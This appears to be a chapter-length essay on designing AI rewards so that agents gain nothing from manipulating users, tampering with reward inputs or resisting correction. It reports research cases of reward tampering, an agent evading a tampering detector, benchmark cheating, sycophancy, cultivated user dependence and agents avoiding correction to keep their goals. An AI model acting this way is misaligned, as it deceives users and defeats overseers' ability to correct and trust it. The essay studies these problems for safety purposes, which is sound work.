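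Each therapy conversation consisted of a single reply, so MONA would not have helped. It might have helped in another setting, where users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. By design, users who went ahead had a good time and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the dangers. If a forecast had determined the reward for the first reply, the later ratings would not have taught the chatbot to do this. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic.

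All their users were simulated, but they cite an experiment with real evaluators by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead people about whether factual answers and code were correct. They expect users to be easier to exploit than paid raters, because users reveal a good deal about themselves in the conversation. A model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it, so it can only exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

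OpenAI encountered a version of this problem with real users after it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) admits that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

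OpenAI's checks before the release did not prevent it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, rated it well, and this persuaded the company to go ahead. OpenAI had therefore used users' approval both to train the model and to judge whether the training had succeeded. A model that had learned to please users would do well on both. OpenAI's own account of the cause doesn't come from a controlled experiment, but it fits what Williams and colleagues found in simulation. The remedies in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* included changes to training and to the model's instructions that explicitly steer it away from sycophancy. Such steering can only target flattery that the company can recognise.

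### Giving the evaluator a helper

Designers can make raters harder to fool by giving them a helper, usually another AI system, that checks each answer and warns of mistakes, omissions or attempts at manipulation. Uesato and colleagues mention two such proposals. Amplification uses the agent itself to help its supervisor, and debate has AI systems argue against each other so that the supervisor has less to work out alone.

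By the path criterion, a helper doesn't remove the incentive to influence approval. The graph has these routes:

answer → rater's judgement → reward

answer → helper's advice → rater's judgement → reward

With the helper added, the agent can still gain by misleading the rater, and can now also gain by misleading the helper.

A good helper can reduce the reward for misleading people. Suppose an honest answer gets a rating of 6, and a misleading one gets 9 if the helper misses the problem and 1 if it catches it. If the helper catches the problem with probability q, the misleading answer averages 9 − 8q, which is less than 6 when q is above 0.375. Even a helper that catches half of all misleading answers may not be good enough, because training will favour whichever kind of misleading answer the helper is worst at catching, and for that kind q could be close to zero.

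Something like this happened to a tampering detector that Uesato and colleagues trained for Unlock Door. When they tested it on an agent that had trained without it, the detector caught tampering in every episode where it occurred. They then trained a new agent with the detector in place, penalising suspected tampering and ending the episode if the detector was confident. The new agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84 per cent of episodes, and in 46 per cent of all episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

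Williams and colleagues used a model to screen training conversations. Harm was easier to recognise in the therapy conversations than in the booking task, and the model removed most of the harmful ones, but the chatbot could still learn to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. Reading the chatbot's written reasoning might not have helped much, because the chatbot almost always described the harmful advice there as good for the user.

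Nobody knows how well a weaker helper can check a much more capable agent, and the helper might cooperate with the agent against the rater if its own training gives it something to gain.

Still, helpers deal with the part of the problem that MONA doesn't address, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining the two. MONA removes the reward for schemes that need several steps, so the helper only has to judge whether each step is acceptable by itself. This works best if designers keep the steps small, because an agent that writes an entire program in one step can hide a lot in it.

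### Judging before the results are in

Both decoupled approval and MONA require people to judge actions by what they expect to happen rather than what did happen. Suppose the assistant books the traveller a seat that turns out to be next to a noisy door. Under ordinary training, she gives it a poor rating after the journey, and the assistant learns to avoid such seats. Under decoupled approval, the assistant asks her about a different seat that she has never sat in, and Uesato and colleagues note that approval is harder to give when the supervisor has to imagine the result. Under MONA, she rates the booking she was given, but without taking the journey into account. She can mark down seats near the door in future, so the assistant may still learn to avoid them, but more slowly and only if she realises that the door was the problem.

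People can also discover lies by seeing the results. A buyer who used the product, for example, would discover that the claim about 8K resolution was false. *RLHS* proposes showing raters a simulation of the advice's consequences before they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this can reduce sycophancy within a single answer, which MONA can't do. But it also makes approval depend on outcomes, which brought the hidden nationality back in the loan task. They think foresight combined with other checks on each step will be safer for systems much more capable than people.

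The choice should depend on whether the answer or its result is more likely to fool the rater. Waiting for the result helps a buyer, who can see whether a screen is as sharp as the assistant promised. But waiting could mislead an overseer of the loan model, who would see a string of decisions that earned full marks.

Agents also lose the reward for good plans whose merit the approver can't foresee. In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer rating that move in advance would probably have marked it down, and Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn. A MONA agent can still do better than the people who guide it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the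 agent will earn at least as much reward as the expert, because recognising a good step is enough to teach it. The agent gives up only strategies, both harmful and brilliant, that the approver can't recognise as good.

Designers can recover some of these plans by letting the agent explain an action before the overseer rates it. But the agent can also use the explanation to persuade the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that allowing explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

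Designers can also let the agent optimise over several steps at a time. In Camera Dropbox, agents with longer horizons both solved the task and blocked the camera more often. When the experimenters changed the game so that blocking the camera took more boxes, agents could plan further ahead before they started blocking it. Outside a game, designers wouldn't know how many steps the shortest harmful scheme takes. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because people could probably still detect and correct reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them all.

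## What happens when reward inputs are protected?

Protecting approval outright has a serious drawback, because designers need a traveller's rating to respond to what the assistant does. They never need the assistant to alter the log that stores the rating, and in the travel example, protecting the log removed the reward for tampering without changing the score of any other action.

It's easy to describe what a stored rating should be, since it's just the rating the traveller gave. The log still counts as delicate because designers may be unable to enforce a penalty for changing it. As *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out, a reward function can't penalize the agent once the agent has replaced it. A penalty from a system the agent can't reach can work, but only as long as the agent doesn't find a way to reach that system.

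Everitt, Hutter and colleagues distinguish tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with the information that goes into it. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, so a capable agent might use it to set its own score. In a hypothetical example of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a fault in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

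Reward inputs are the strongest candidates for protection, partly because legitimate help rarely works by changing them. An exception is repairing a log that is losing ratings, which would earn the agent no credit. Reward inputs are also easier to keep stable than anything in a person's head. A traveller's opinions may shift whenever she reads something, but a number on a separate computer stays the same unless something writes to it. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as reward functions.

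Designers need both isolation and protection. Isolation prevents accidents like those in the Unlock Door game, where even an agent with nothing to gain sometimes disturbed the blocks that carried its feedback. Protection removes the agent's reason to break through the isolation. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption alone to stop increasingly capable agents.

Current AI agents often game their scoring. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult tasks with opportunities to cheat, such as a file containing the answer, and their overall cheating rates ranged from 11 to 78 per cent. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. But protecting the program that scores an agent wouldn't stop the agent from copying an answer, because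 copying doesn't alter that program.

The evidence that models will alter their own reward is weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to. This happened less than 1 per cent of the time, and after a training sequence that might never arise naturally. However, further training to discourage the behaviour didn't eliminate it.

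### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues compare several designs in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. One number sets the reward for each rock and another sets the reward for each diamond. Each number is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but at the start the numbers reward rocks instead. If the agent walks over the user's square, she corrects both numbers. Each number also has its own square, and the agent flips the number by stepping on it. An ordinary agent sets both numbers to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

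One remedy, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to score the whole future with the reward function in place when the agent decides. At step k the agent maximises

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t)

where S_t is the situation at step t and Θ_t is the reward function in place at that step. Flipping a number no longer raises the agent's score directly, because the sum uses the numbers from before the flip. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a path-specific objective with a fixed-value default, like the frozen preference model.

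The agent's later actions will still follow whichever reward function is in place at the time, and designers have to choose whether the agent takes this into account. Suppose it has time to deliver four objects. If it avoids the user, it will deliver four rocks, worth 4 points under today's function. If it meets her, it will switch to diamonds, for a total of −4 under today's function. An agent that anticipates the switch would score 8 points lower by accepting correction, so it walks around her and gathers rocks.

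An agent that ignores the switch plans as if it will deliver rocks whether or not it meets her, so it has no reason to avoid her. In the grid, she stands on its most direct route, so it meets her. She corrects the numbers, and it gathers diamonds from its next decision onwards. If she had stood off to one side, it would have had no reason to go to her and would have kept gathering rocks.

The anticipating agent still has an incentive to control its reward function, because a directed path remains:

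action → later reward function → later action → later situation → today's score

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the agent can use this path only to preserve the reward function it has. The assumptions are that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, carries no information about how the world works, and scores situations without regard to which reward function is in place. The first assumption fails if, for example, an agent could win people's cooperation by showing them that it had changed its goals. For the agent that ignores later changes, the first and third assumptions are enough to remove any incentive to influence the function.

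Neither agent is better in every case. The anticipating agent protects its reward function from accidental damage, but also from the user's corrections. The other agent accepts those corrections but can waste a lot of effort, for instance by filling the goal area with rocks and then having to clear them out to make room for diamonds.

### Treating the user's answer as evidence

Designers can give an agent a reason to seek correction by treating what the user wants as a fixed fact that the agent doesn't know. Her instructions and ratings are then evidence of what she wants. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this direct learning. In the grid world, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to her as soon as possible, and it disregards any source it knows to be unreliable.

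In an invented example, a traveller is equally likely to want a window seat or an aisle seat. The best window seat is worth 10 to her if she wants a window, the best aisle seat is worth 6 if she wants an aisle, and the wrong kind is worth nothing. The assistant can book without asking, ask a neutral question, or ask a leading question that every traveller answers with "window".

| What the assistant does | Her answer sets the goal | Her answer is evidence of a fixed wish |
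|---|---|---|
| Books a window seat without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Asks a neutral question | 8 | 8 |
| Asks a leading question | 10 | 5 |

Suppose an assistant asks a traveller whether she wants an aisle or a window seat. If her answer sets the assistant's goal, the assistant gains by steering her towards the answer that is easier to satisfy. A leading question is useless to the assistant when her answer is only evidence of what she wants, because travellers who want an aisle seat and those who want a window would give the same answer.

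Direct learning depends on the designers knowing how people's words relate to their wishes. The agent never observes those wishes, so it can't learn this relation from experience. If the designers forgot that people tend to agree with leading questions, the assistant would score both questions at 8 and have no reason to prefer the neutral one.

Counterfactual rewards avoid some of this difficulty. The agent pursues the reward function that would have been in place if it had followed a safe policy that the designers chose in advance. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope in an hour can write its own. If it must instead maximise the one that would have been there if nobody had switched the agent on, it can still write in the envelope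 but gains nothing by doing so.

In the grid world, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how she makes corrections can predict that she would have changed the numbers to favour diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. In the seat example, the safe policy could be to ask the neutral question. Asking a leading question would then score 5, because half the time the traveller would have answered "aisle" to the neutral one.

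### When the agent can choose what it learns

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way of learning a reward function as uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the agent's environment. The agent can discover these facts but can't change them. If h is everything the agent has done and seen, then

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

where each μ is an environment the agent might be in. Its actions affect what it finds out about μ, but not which reward function R goes with each μ.

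They also define a weaker property, unriggability, which holds when the agent can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. An agent can still misuse unriggable learning. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess-playing agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The agent is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the learning is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

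Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with an agent that asks its mother or father whether to become a banker or a doctor. The agent moves around a small grid and loses 0.1 per move. Reaching the money is worth 10 if the answer was "banker", and reaching the stethoscope is worth 1 if the answer was "doctor". The first parent it asks determines its reward function. If it asks neither, its score is the average of the two reward functions. They compared this agent with a counterfactual one, whose reward function was always the one its mother would have named.

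When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking and went straight to the money. It scored itself 4.9, but earned −0.1 by the reward function both parents would have named. The counterfactual agent fetched the stethoscope and earned 0.9. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent took a detour to ask its mother and earned 9.5. Going straight to the money would have earned it 9.9.

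In another test, all four combinations of answers were equally likely. This made the learning unriggable, but the agent asked its father because he was closer. It scored 5.2 when judged by his answers and 2.45 when judged by its mother's, while the counterfactual agent averaged 5.0. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the father's answer was wrong only because the experimenters had chosen to treat the mother's as correct.

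Uninfluenceable learning is hard to combine with human correction. Armstrong and colleagues say that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a lot in advance. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent learns in an uninfluenceable way but ignores the possibility that people will later change how it learns. The agent then has no reason to resist such a change, and if its learning goes wrong, the user can make it stop learning and keep its current reward function.

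### Scoring the agent's own estimate

None of these designs alone stops an agent from feeding a sensor false input. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe another version of the grid world in which the agent can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. If the reward function counts the diamonds in the image, the agent covers the lens with pictures and looks at the goal area.

Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's own estimate of the world instead. An agent that plans needs to track where the diamonds really are, and one that remembers taping up a picture has no reason to count the picture as a diamond. Similarly, the self-driving car's earlier movements would show that it hadn't arrived.

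However, the reward function must be able to interpret the estimate. An agent might represent 90 per cent confidence that it has finished its task as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still used the old representation would then reward the opposite behaviour. Designers again have to choose whether the agent anticipates changes to its way of estimating, which may give it an incentive to prevent them, or ignores them, which gives it no such incentive.

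### When the user's wishes can change

In the seat example, a leading question changes only what the traveller says. A 2022 analysis considers what happens if an agent can also change what people want. It adds this possibility to the graphs by Everitt, Hutter and colleagues and looks for a path from the agent's actions through people's beliefs to the reward. "Beliefs" here means whatever determines the reward function a person would endorse, including their preferences. The argument is a rough sketch, and no experiments support it.

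Its example is an AI chief executive that runs a company for its shareholders. At first they care only about profit. Then strong evidence emerges that the company is contributing to global warming, and they would now accept less profit in return for lower emissions.

| Design | Path through the shareholders' beliefs | What the AI could gain by influencing them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | action → beliefs → reward function → reward | a goal that is easier to achieve |
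| Current reward function, anticipating changes | action → beliefs → later reward function → later actions → profit → reward | continued pursuit of profit |
| Current reward function, ignoring changes | none | nothing |
| Direct learning | action → beliefs → reward | shareholders who are easier to satisfy |
| Counterfactual reward | none, if designers can predict beliefs under the safe policy | nothing |

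The AI that anticipates changes can keep its goal without touching its own code, so securing the code better wouldn't prevent this. It could give the shareholders false figures for the company's emissions, or try to convince them that global warming isn't real, so that they never ask it to change course.

Direct learning is affected most because it was safe only if the traveller's wish was fixed. If the leading question really makes her want a window seat, her answer is true and the window seat satisfies her. The assistant then scores 10 for steering her, just as it would if her answer had set the goal.

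The agent that ignores changes has no such path. According to the analysis, it may behave erratically when its reward function changes. The analysis's conclusion that this agent would try to preserve people's beliefs doesn't follow from its own graph, in which the agent gains nothing by doing so.

Counterfactual rewards remove the path only if designers can work out what the shareholders would have believed under the safe policy. To learn how beliefs change, designers might have to expose some people to the manipulation they hope to prevent. According to the analysis, designers who knew which questions were safe could also ask those questions themselves. That goes too far, since a list of questions leaves no way to follow up on an unexpected answer, but the objection is serious for an agent that talks freely with people over many months.

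The analysis also proposes using each round of feedback only to train a new agent. The old agent then can't benefit from having changed people's beliefs, so it has no incentive to shape their later feedback. Anthropic has trained a new model after each round of feedback, though for other reasons. However, the new agent still learns from people the old one influenced, and if they rated flattering answers highly, it learns to flatter.

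The two examples call for different remedies. The shareholders may have cared about the climate all along. If so, false emissions figures change only their beliefs, which designers can score for accuracy. The traveller's wish for a window seat is a preference, so designers have to protect it instead.

### Questions, corrections and changes of mind

The designs differ in how much ordinary helpfulness they preserve. An agent that optimises its current reward function and ignores later changes has no reason to ask a clarifying question, because it doesn't plan to use the answer. Direct learners have a reason to ask, as do counterfactual agents if the answer would help them work out what the user would have said under the safe policy. In the seat example, the neutral question raises the score from 5 to 8. But the same incentive could lead an agent to press for answers the user doesn't want to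 give, and Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention forceful interrogation as a possible result.

An agent that ignores later changes also accepts corrections most readily. A direct learner may reject a genuine correction if it wrongly judges the correction uninformative. A counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the person might not have made under the safe policy. Suppose the assistant books the traveller a seat by a noisy door, and she tells it never to do that again. If the safe policy was to ask only about windows and aisles, she might never have sat by the door or complained about it, so the assistant would disregard her complaint.

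A direct learner that assumes a fixed wish can also be slow to adapt when the user changes her mind. Suppose it starts with no view about which seat the traveller wants, and assumes that what she says matches her wish 80 per cent of the time. Each request then multiplies the odds by 4. She asks for a window seat on three trips, then hurts her back and asks for an aisle seat so that she can stand up. The odds that she wants a window are still

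4 × 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 16 to 1

so the assistant books a window seat. It would take two more requests for an aisle seat before the odds were even.

Designers can fix this by allowing for the possibility that her wish changes over time. The assistant could then learn from her latest request that she now wants an aisle seat. But if its reward always depends on her current wish, the assistant can also increase that reward by talking her back into wanting a window seat. The designers then face the same problem as with Diana's coach, because the reward should reflect a change caused by her injury but not one caused by the assistant's persuasion.

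## When does removing the incentive fail to keep people safe?

Protection can fail even when designers have chosen a sensible variable and the agent gains nothing by influencing it. The agent may still change that variable by accident, or influence something else about the person that nobody thought to protect. The designers may also have compared the person's state with the wrong alternative, or be unable to work out what the alternative would have been. These problems affect all four variables to different degrees.

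### Side effects that look like manipulation

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, defines an impact incentive as an agent's tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps the agent earn reward or is only a side effect. Protecting a user's opinions removes the instrumental control incentive but can leave an impact incentive, because the recommender's posts still reach the real user and the qualities that make a post worth showing may also change her opinions.

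Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that removing the incentive can fail to protect people. In their example, an agent in a mobile game picks opponents for new players and earns money when they buy equipment. A new player loses to a stronger opponent who carries an expensive, flashy sword. She concludes that the sword made the difference and buys one, although a cheaper longsword is just as good. To prevent this, the designers score each match by what she would have bought with her original ranking of the two swords. Losing to an opponent with either sword teaches her that swords are useful, and with her original ranking she would then buy the longsword, so the agent gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

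This works because what she learns about the game has nothing to do with how she ranks the swords. Suppose instead that players with flashy swords also tend to fight in ways that teach newcomers more, and that newcomers who learn more spend more. The agent then picks flashy opponents because they teach more, and the player's ranking shifts as it would if the agent were rewarded for shifting it.

According to Armstrong and Gorman, removing the incentive can fail to protect a variable that shares mutual information with the reward, meaning that knowing one helps to predict the other. An agent can then learn to behave as if it were manipulating that variable. In a reply to their post, the researchers who had defined control incentives agreed that the lack of an incentive doesn't make a variable safe from influence. They had added "instrumental" to their term to distinguish having an incentive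 to control a variable from influencing it.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the argument to a recommender where the content that most interests a user, given their current worldview, would also radicalise them. In an invented example, a user's opinion starts at 2 on a scale from 0 (moderate) to 10 (extreme). The user is most likely to click on a post one point more extreme than their own opinion, and each post moves them halfway towards it. The designers protect opinion and measure it afresh every day, so the recommender is rewarded only for how well a post suits the user as they are that day. On the first day it shows a post at 3, and the user moves to 2.5. On the second day it shows a post at 3.5. After ten days the user is at 7, although the recommender was never rewarded for moving them.

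If the designers had held the user's opinion at its original value of 2, the recommender would have shown a post at 3 every day, and the user would have settled close to 3. But that default risks lock-in if the user becomes more moderate for their own reasons.

Carey and colleagues had warned more generally that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy, because pursuing the second can lead to the same decisions as pursuing the first. Designers can look for proxies by checking how well a post's clicks predict the change in opinion that follows. If the two are closely linked, designers could add a penalty or restrict which posts are available. If every available post changes people's opinions, restricting the posts is the only option, because no way of scoring them would prevent a change.

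Side effects on preferences are the most serious. Preferences drifted in simulation even when a recommender chose articles at random, and designers have no agreed standard for telling harmful drift from harmless drift. Agents change beliefs at least as easily, but a change of belief does little harm if what the agent says is true. Side effects can also distort approval, since a polite answer may get a better rating than it deserves. They hardly affect a rating stored on an isolated computer.

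### Variables left off the list

An agent that gains nothing by changing a person's beliefs or preferences may still gain by changing her mood, her loyalty, her attention or how much she relies on it. Designers can easily overlook these variables because a graph may be accurate without them. Another reply to Armstrong and Gorman's post points out that replacing a path through a variable with a single arrow leaves the graph's predictions unchanged. If the designers leave out the traveller's mood, the arrow from action to approval includes the effect of the agent's actions on approval through mood. They keep that arrow because it also represents the approval the agent earns through good service.

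Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that gains by making a person rely on it. The adviser can only send messages. In each round, the person follows its advice with probability ε and otherwise does what she would have done anyway, so ε measures her reliance. Oberman gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for driving directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, she can't find the way alone. Her goals haven't changed, so protecting her preferences wouldn't have helped, and she needn't have any false beliefs about the roads.

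The adviser chooses between two kinds of message. A plain answer earns the most approval for its content. A cultivating message, which flatters the person or encourages dependence, earns c less but raises her reliance from ε to

ε + η(1 − ε)

where η measures how strongly the message builds reliance. A person who relies on the adviser questions it less and rates it more highly, so each round's approval also includes a bonus of α × ε. A cultivating message therefore costs the adviser c once and earns it up to αη in every later round.

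In the minimal example, α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, and each round counts for 95 per cent as much as the one before. If the person starts with no reliance, one cultivating message at the beginning costs 0.1 and later returns

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …)

with one term for each remaining round. In a session of 15 rounds this comes to 0.097, and in a session of 16 rounds to 0.102. The best policy for the adviser is therefore never to cultivate in 15-round sessions and to start cultivating in 16-round ones. Testers who tried it only in 15-round conversations would see nothing wrong.

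In the example, the person's own choice is a hard task worth 1 to her, and the adviser recommends an easy alternative worth nothing. If the session had no end and reliance never faded, Oberman's formulas imply that the adviser would cultivate her reliance for 64 rounds, after which she would follow its advice about 47 per cent of the time and lose almost half the value of what she does.

### Capping or resetting the adviser's influence

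Oberman shows that designers guarantee very little by checking at launch that people mostly ignore the adviser, because its messages then change how much people rely on it. He compares two stronger safeguards.

A cap keeps ε below a limit whatever happens in the conversation. In the minimal example, a cap of 0.2 means that the person loses at most 0.2 per round. The adviser still has an incentive to cultivate until it reaches the cap, however, and the cap doesn't undo harm that has already happened. Suppose that following one piece of bad advice would leave her permanently worse off, and the adviser recommends it in every round. Even with a cap of 0.05, the chance that she will have followed it within 50 rounds is

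1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92

A reset returns the person's reliance on the adviser to its starting level after a fixed number of rounds. If sessions are short enough, 15 rounds or fewer in the example, the adviser has no incentive to cultivate reliance because it would never recover what it gave up to do so. But a reset doesn't limit the adviser's influence within a session, which could be large if the person trusted it from the start, and it can't reverse earlier harm. Real resets may also be weaker than the one in the model, because deleting an assistant's memory of a user doesn't remove the user's habit of doing what the assistant suggests.

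A cap also limits good advice along with bad, and a reset removes the continuity that makes a long-term assistant useful.

Designers could instead add reliance to the list of protected variables. If they scored later rounds as if ε had stayed at its default, a cultivating message would lower the adviser's score by 0.1 with no later gain, however long the session. MONA would also remove the incentive, because the adviser makes up that loss only through approval in later rounds. This assumes that the overseer doesn't count a user's growing dependence as a benefit.

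Oberman's results are proofs about a simple model, with invented numbers and no data about real users. They depend on the assumption that people rate the same answers more highly when they rely on an adviser. Otherwise, the adviser would gain nothing from encouraging reliance.

### An agent that shuts down when asked

An agent can also respect one crucial human decision and still influence people in other ways. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, study when a person can safely rely on being able to shut an agent down. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

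- it shuts down whenever the person asks,
- it ensures that the person asks whenever letting it continue would be worse than shutting it down, and
- shutting it down never leaves the person, on average, below a neutral level of well-being.

Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent doesn't harm the person on average. But it can still influence her mood, her preferences and her instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it also does enough good. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power. She would have no reason to shut it down, because the cure outweighs the manipulation.

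They also discuss a path-specific objective that protects the shutdown instruction itself. Under this objective, the agent has no incentive to influence the instruction and has a reason to prepare for being shut down. But it also has no incentive to tell the person what she needs to know to decide well.

Displacement is worst when designers protect only reward inputs, because every route through the person stays open. Holding approval fixed would close most of those routes, but the agent would then lose credit for good service. Designers can instead keep adding protected variables, but each addition takes away more of what the agent could usefully do. The second reply to Armstrong and Gorman suggests that a game company that protected enough variables might as well choose opponents at random.

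### What would she have believed otherwise?

A path-specific objective compares the traveller's state with what it would have been under a default, and the choice of default can favour one outcome over another. Suppose the assistant can book one of two trains with equally good seats. The first is run by a partner company and is on time 60 per cent of the time, while the second is run by a rival and is on time 80 per cent of the time. The designers protect the traveller's beliefs about both trains and score each booking as 2 + 10×B, where B is the probability she would give, under the default, to that train being on time.

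| What the traveller would otherwise have had | Belief about partner's train | Belief about rival's train | Score for partner's train | Score for rival's train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| An independent punctuality website | 0.6 | 0.8 | 8 | 10 |
| An earlier assistant that promoted the partner | 0.95 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 7 |

With all three defaults, the assistant gains nothing by lying to her. But with the last one, it books the less punctual train because it scores each booking as if she still believed the earlier assistant's exaggerations. The last default is likely to be the most convenient, since a company usually has plenty of records of how customers behaved with its previous system.

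Defaulting to silence leaves the assistant indifferent between a good train and a bad one, even though silence seems neutral. It would also preserve any mistaken view the traveller already had of the rival.

Defaults are easiest to choose for reward inputs, because the stored rating should be the one the user gave. For beliefs, designers can at least prefer a source that has proved accurate. Defaults are hardest to choose for preferences, because a user's taste in films might have developed differently through television, friends or last year's recommender, and no fact determines which of these tastes the new recommender should serve.

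What a person could do without the assistant can also change while she uses it. Oberman compares her throughout with someone who never had the adviser, and acknowledges that people's unaided skills decay when they stop using them. For a driver who has followed directions for a year, "without the assistant" could mean that she never had it and knows the city, or that she switches her phone off today and is lost. An objective that starts from her current state at each decision uses the second comparison, so it treats her lost skill as normal. The first comparison takes the loss into account, but designers would have to estimate how well she would know the city if she had never had the assistant, and that estimate would get less reliable every year. Neither a cap nor a reset restores the lost skill.

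### Variables that designers can't observe

Designers also have to measure the variable they protect. They can't separate belief from preference using ratings, and clicks are often even less informative. To score posts by a user's original opinions, a recommender needs a fairly accurate model of those opinions. According to the second reply to Armstrong and Gorman, a company probably couldn't build one from a single person's clicks. In practice, the company would pool data from users with similar interests, but past recommendations have already changed many of those users.

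A partial measurement protects only part of the variable. Suppose a survey records which side of a political issue a user takes but not how strongly she feels about it. The designers can then hold her side fixed, but the recommender still gets credit for the extra clicks that come from making her angrier.

Reward inputs are again the easiest to check, because an auditor can compare a stored rating with the one a user submitted. Beliefs come next, since people can state them as probabilities, and preferences are the hardest.

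Someone must also decide which variables to draw and where to put the arrows. Farquhar and colleagues list this as an obstacle to using their method, because in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables.

### What experiments can't show

Even if designers could measure everything, an experiment could supply the protected score only for effects within a single step. In that case, they show a polarising post (a) to some users and a balanced post (ā) to others, and measure opinions and clicks in both groups. They then calculate

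score(a) = Σ_z E[ U | a, z ] × P(z | ā)

This takes the average clicks the polarising post gets at each opinion z and weights them by how common that opinion is among people who saw the balanced post. It works if no hidden factor influences both opinions and clicks.

This method fails over several steps because the first action changes other things that later affect both the protected variable and the reward. A better experiment wouldn't help, as an invented example shows. A site can open the evening with a quiz or a video, and either one makes half its users stay late. Everyone who stays late gets angry. Users who are both still there and angry click 10 times, and the rest don't click at all. The designers make anger the protected variable and the quiz the default. To score the video, they need to know how often a user would click if she stayed as long as the video would keep her but was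 only as angry as the quiz would have made her.

| Who stays late | Average clicks after the quiz | Average clicks after the video | Protected score of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same half after either | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One half after the quiz, the other half after the video | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the same people stay after either opening, those who stay for the video would also have stayed for the quiz and become angry, so they still count as clicking. If different people stay, those who stay for the video would have gone home calm after the quiz, so they count as staying without clicking.

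A trial that assigns users to the quiz or the video gives the same results in both cases. Enlarging the trial wouldn't help, and neither would controlling how long people stay and how angry they get. The designers would have to know what the same person would have done that evening after the other opening, and nobody can observe both. They could show her the quiz on Monday and the video on Tuesday, but this works only if the quiz doesn't change how she reacts to the video. That assumption is risky when the designers are worried that the site changes its users.

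In a simulator, they can run the same evening twice with the same chance events. They first run it with the quiz and record how angry each user gets. They then run it with the video, replace each user's anger with the recorded value, and count the clicks. This gives an exact score for the simulated users. But whoever built the simulator had to decide whether the quiz and the video keep the same people, which the trial couldn't establish. Farquhar and colleagues note that weaker assumptions can sometimes give a range instead of an exact score. Here, the trial shows only that the score lies between 0 and 5.

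Designers can also look for side effects by training a protected agent on simulated users and checking whether the protected variable changes for the worse. Even one harmful result from ordinary behaviour shows that the variable isn't stable in that simulation. Harmless results are weaker evidence, because real users may react in ways that the simulator leaves out.
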